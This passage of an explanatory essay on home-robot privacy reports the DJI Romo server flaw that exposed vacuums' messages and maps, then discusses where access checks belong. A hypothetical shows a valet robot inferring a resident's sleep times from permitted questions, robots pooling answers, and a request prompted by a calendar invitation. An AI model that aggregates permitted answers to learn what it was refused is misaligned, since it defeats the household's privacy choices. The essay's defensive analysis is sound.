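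The most detailed account is Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, reposted from the news site The Verge. Azdoufal demonstrated his access live to a Verge reporter. Within nine minutes, his laptop had catalogued 6,700 DJI devices and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. The reporter gave him the serial number of a colleague's vacuum, and he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. Minutes later, he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

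There is less evidence about cameras. Azdoufal said he had watched and listened through a friend's vacuum, but DJI had restricted that access before the demonstration. The reporter saw video only from Azdoufal's own vacuum, which Azdoufal accessed without its security PIN. DJI acknowledged that the fault could in theory have exposed live video.

#### What went wrong

The vacuums send messages to a server, which sorts them into topics, and an app subscribes to the topics it needs. DroneXL (2026) reports that the server had no access controls for individual topics. It authenticated Azdoufal, a real customer with a valid token, but didn't check which devices he was authorized to access, so he could receive messages from everyone's vacuums.

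DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* confirms a "backend validation issue". The company says it found the fault itself in late January and has seen no evidence that anyone misused data, but Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. DJI released a fix on 8 February that missed some servers, and completed it on 10 February. About half an hour before the live demonstration, DJI had told The Verge that the problem was already solved. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI had also patched the PIN flaw by late February.

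#### Why Ana's settings wouldn't have helped

Suppose the valet robot's maker had made the same mistake. Ana has given the robot an ordinary account and a narrow token, and has hidden the bedroom sensor from it. A stranger can still request the robot's messages from the maker's server and receive them. That request never reaches the house, so the software that applies Ana's settings can't refuse it. The family's router shows only the robot's usual connection to its maker.

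Encryption on that connection wouldn't help either. DJI said the Romo had always encrypted what it sent to the server, but this protects data only on the way there. The server could read the messages when they arrived, and passed them to any customer who subscribed.

Ana could have cut the robot off from the internet altogether. She then couldn't use its app away from home, and a robot whose language model runs on its maker's servers would probably stop working. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists a mode that would keep the Romo's video and maps off the internet, but marks it "coming soon".

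Certificates would have been a poor guide to the Romo's security. It obtained several in 2025, including one for a European security standard that covers default passwords and software updates, but certification evidently did not reveal a missing check on the server. A 2026 test of the Romo P2 and its app found no critical, high or medium risks. This is better evidence about the current product, though DJI's short summary mentions only the device and the app, not the server.

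Hackers took over Ecovacs vacuums in 2024, and South Korean government agencies found flaws in three vacuums from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal in 2025. The same agencies rated Samsung and LG highly, so the choice of maker matters.

The server should confirm on every request that the account may read from the device. The maker can also upload less data, or encrypt it so that only the family's own devices can read it. A missing check would then expose much less.

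### Permitted answers that add up

Suppose the house lets the robot send Q1 at any hour, because it sometimes tidies at night. The robot asks every half hour from 22:00 to 07:00, which makes 19 questions. One night's answers look like this:

| Time | Is anyone in the bedroom? |
|---|---|
| 22:00, 22:30 | No |
| 23:00 to 03:00 | Yes |
| 03:30 | No |
| 04:00 to 06:30 | Yes |
| 07:00 | No |

The home system would probably have refused to answer "How did Ana sleep?", but it has disclosed most of the answer. Someone went to bed between 22:30 and 23:00, was up at 03:30, and left the room between 06:30 and 07:00, so the night lasted between seven and a half and eight and a half hours.

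More nights sharpen the picture. If the robot takes the middle of each half hour as its guess, it is never more than 15 minutes out. Suppose bedtimes fall at random within the gaps between questions, which are *d* minutes long. The typical error in the average bedtime over *n* nights is then

*d* / √(12*n*)

With *d* = 30, this is about nine minutes after one night and just over two minutes after two weeks. The robot's estimate of the usual bedtime is now more precise than any of its answers.

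Limiting the robot to one question a night slows it down but doesn't prevent it from working out when someone usually goes to bed. It could ask whether the person has gone to bed at 22:00 on ten nights, at 22:30 on ten others and at 23:00 on ten more. If the answer is "yes" once, five times and nine times respectively, the usual bedtime is about 22:30.

A motion sensor may report an empty room when someone is lying still, and an occupied bedroom doesn't prove that anyone is asleep. Ana and Ben also share the room, so the answers don't show which of them they are about. But if Ben has told the robot that he is away this weekend, it can combine facts it was entitled to have and infer that the answers for those two nights are probably about Ana alone.

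#### Answers that carry less

The earlier rule that allowed Q1 only between 09:00 and 18:00 would hide the nights but still show how often Ana lies down in the afternoon. Counting questions helps more if the house totals them across all machines, because the valet robot and the cleaning robot could pool their answers.

The cleanest solution is probably to give an answer that doesn't depend on who is in the room, as suggested earlier for refusals. The house could open the bedroom to robots from ten until noon every day and refuse at all other times. The robot would then learn only the timetable, however often it asked. It should still knock, because someone may occasionally be in the room during those hours.

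#### What the robot sees for itself

All of this assumes that the robot has to ask the house for information. A valet robot charging on the landing might see Ana close the bedroom door at 22:40, and then the house's refusal to tell it would not protect her privacy. According to the report on Digitpatrox, even the much simpler Romo reported every three seconds which room it was cleaning, what it had seen and which obstacles it had met.

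The house system can't control another machine's cameras, so the limit on what the robot records has to be built into the robot. Its maker could let the family mark places where it doesn't record, and could have it delete its footage after each errand. The family can also put the charging dock where the robot's cameras have no view of the bedroom door.

### Where each check belongs

Bucci and colleagues hold that the final decision on access belongs to a verifier trusted by whoever owns the resource. Other components can check a permission earlier, but only to save time. For Q2, this means the house system decides. Once a copy of the log is in a maker's cloud, the cloud answers requests for that copy and has to decide again whether to allow access.

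| Place | What it should check | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Asking agent | Who is speaking, whose ticket fits the request, and whether outside text prompted it | Whether the house should believe it |
| Answering system | Whether this person may have this record through this machine, and how much all the machines have already learned | What the robot sees or repeats |
| Home network | Which machines may reach each other and the internet | Who asked, or what an encrypted message contains |
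| Maker's cloud | Whether this account may read from this device, on every request | Whether a resident with a valid account should see another's records |

The asking agent shouldn't rely on its language model to perform its checks. Bucci and colleagues doubt that language models can keep secrets, and think one probably can't manage an agent's permissions. Their draft includes a proposal by its editor, Alan Karp, for an "agent policy enforcer", an ordinary program that holds the agent's credentials and can block dangerous requests. In the strictest version, the agent can communicate with other systems only through this program.

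For Ana and Ben, the enforcer would pick Joan's ticket when Joan is speaking, and would block a request for the door log that came from a calendar invitation. It would be better on a hub that the family controls than on the robot, where one faulty update from the maker could break both the robot and the enforcer. The draft lists the enforcer as something to prototype, so the family can't buy one yet.

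The home network is the part the family can change today. Many routers can put the robot on a separate network, where it can reach the house system's MCP server but can't contact the bedroom sensor directly. The family can also block the robot's internet access for a day to see which functions still work. If the robot can no longer answer a simple question, its model probably depends on the maker's servers, and the family is relying on checks there that it can't inspect.
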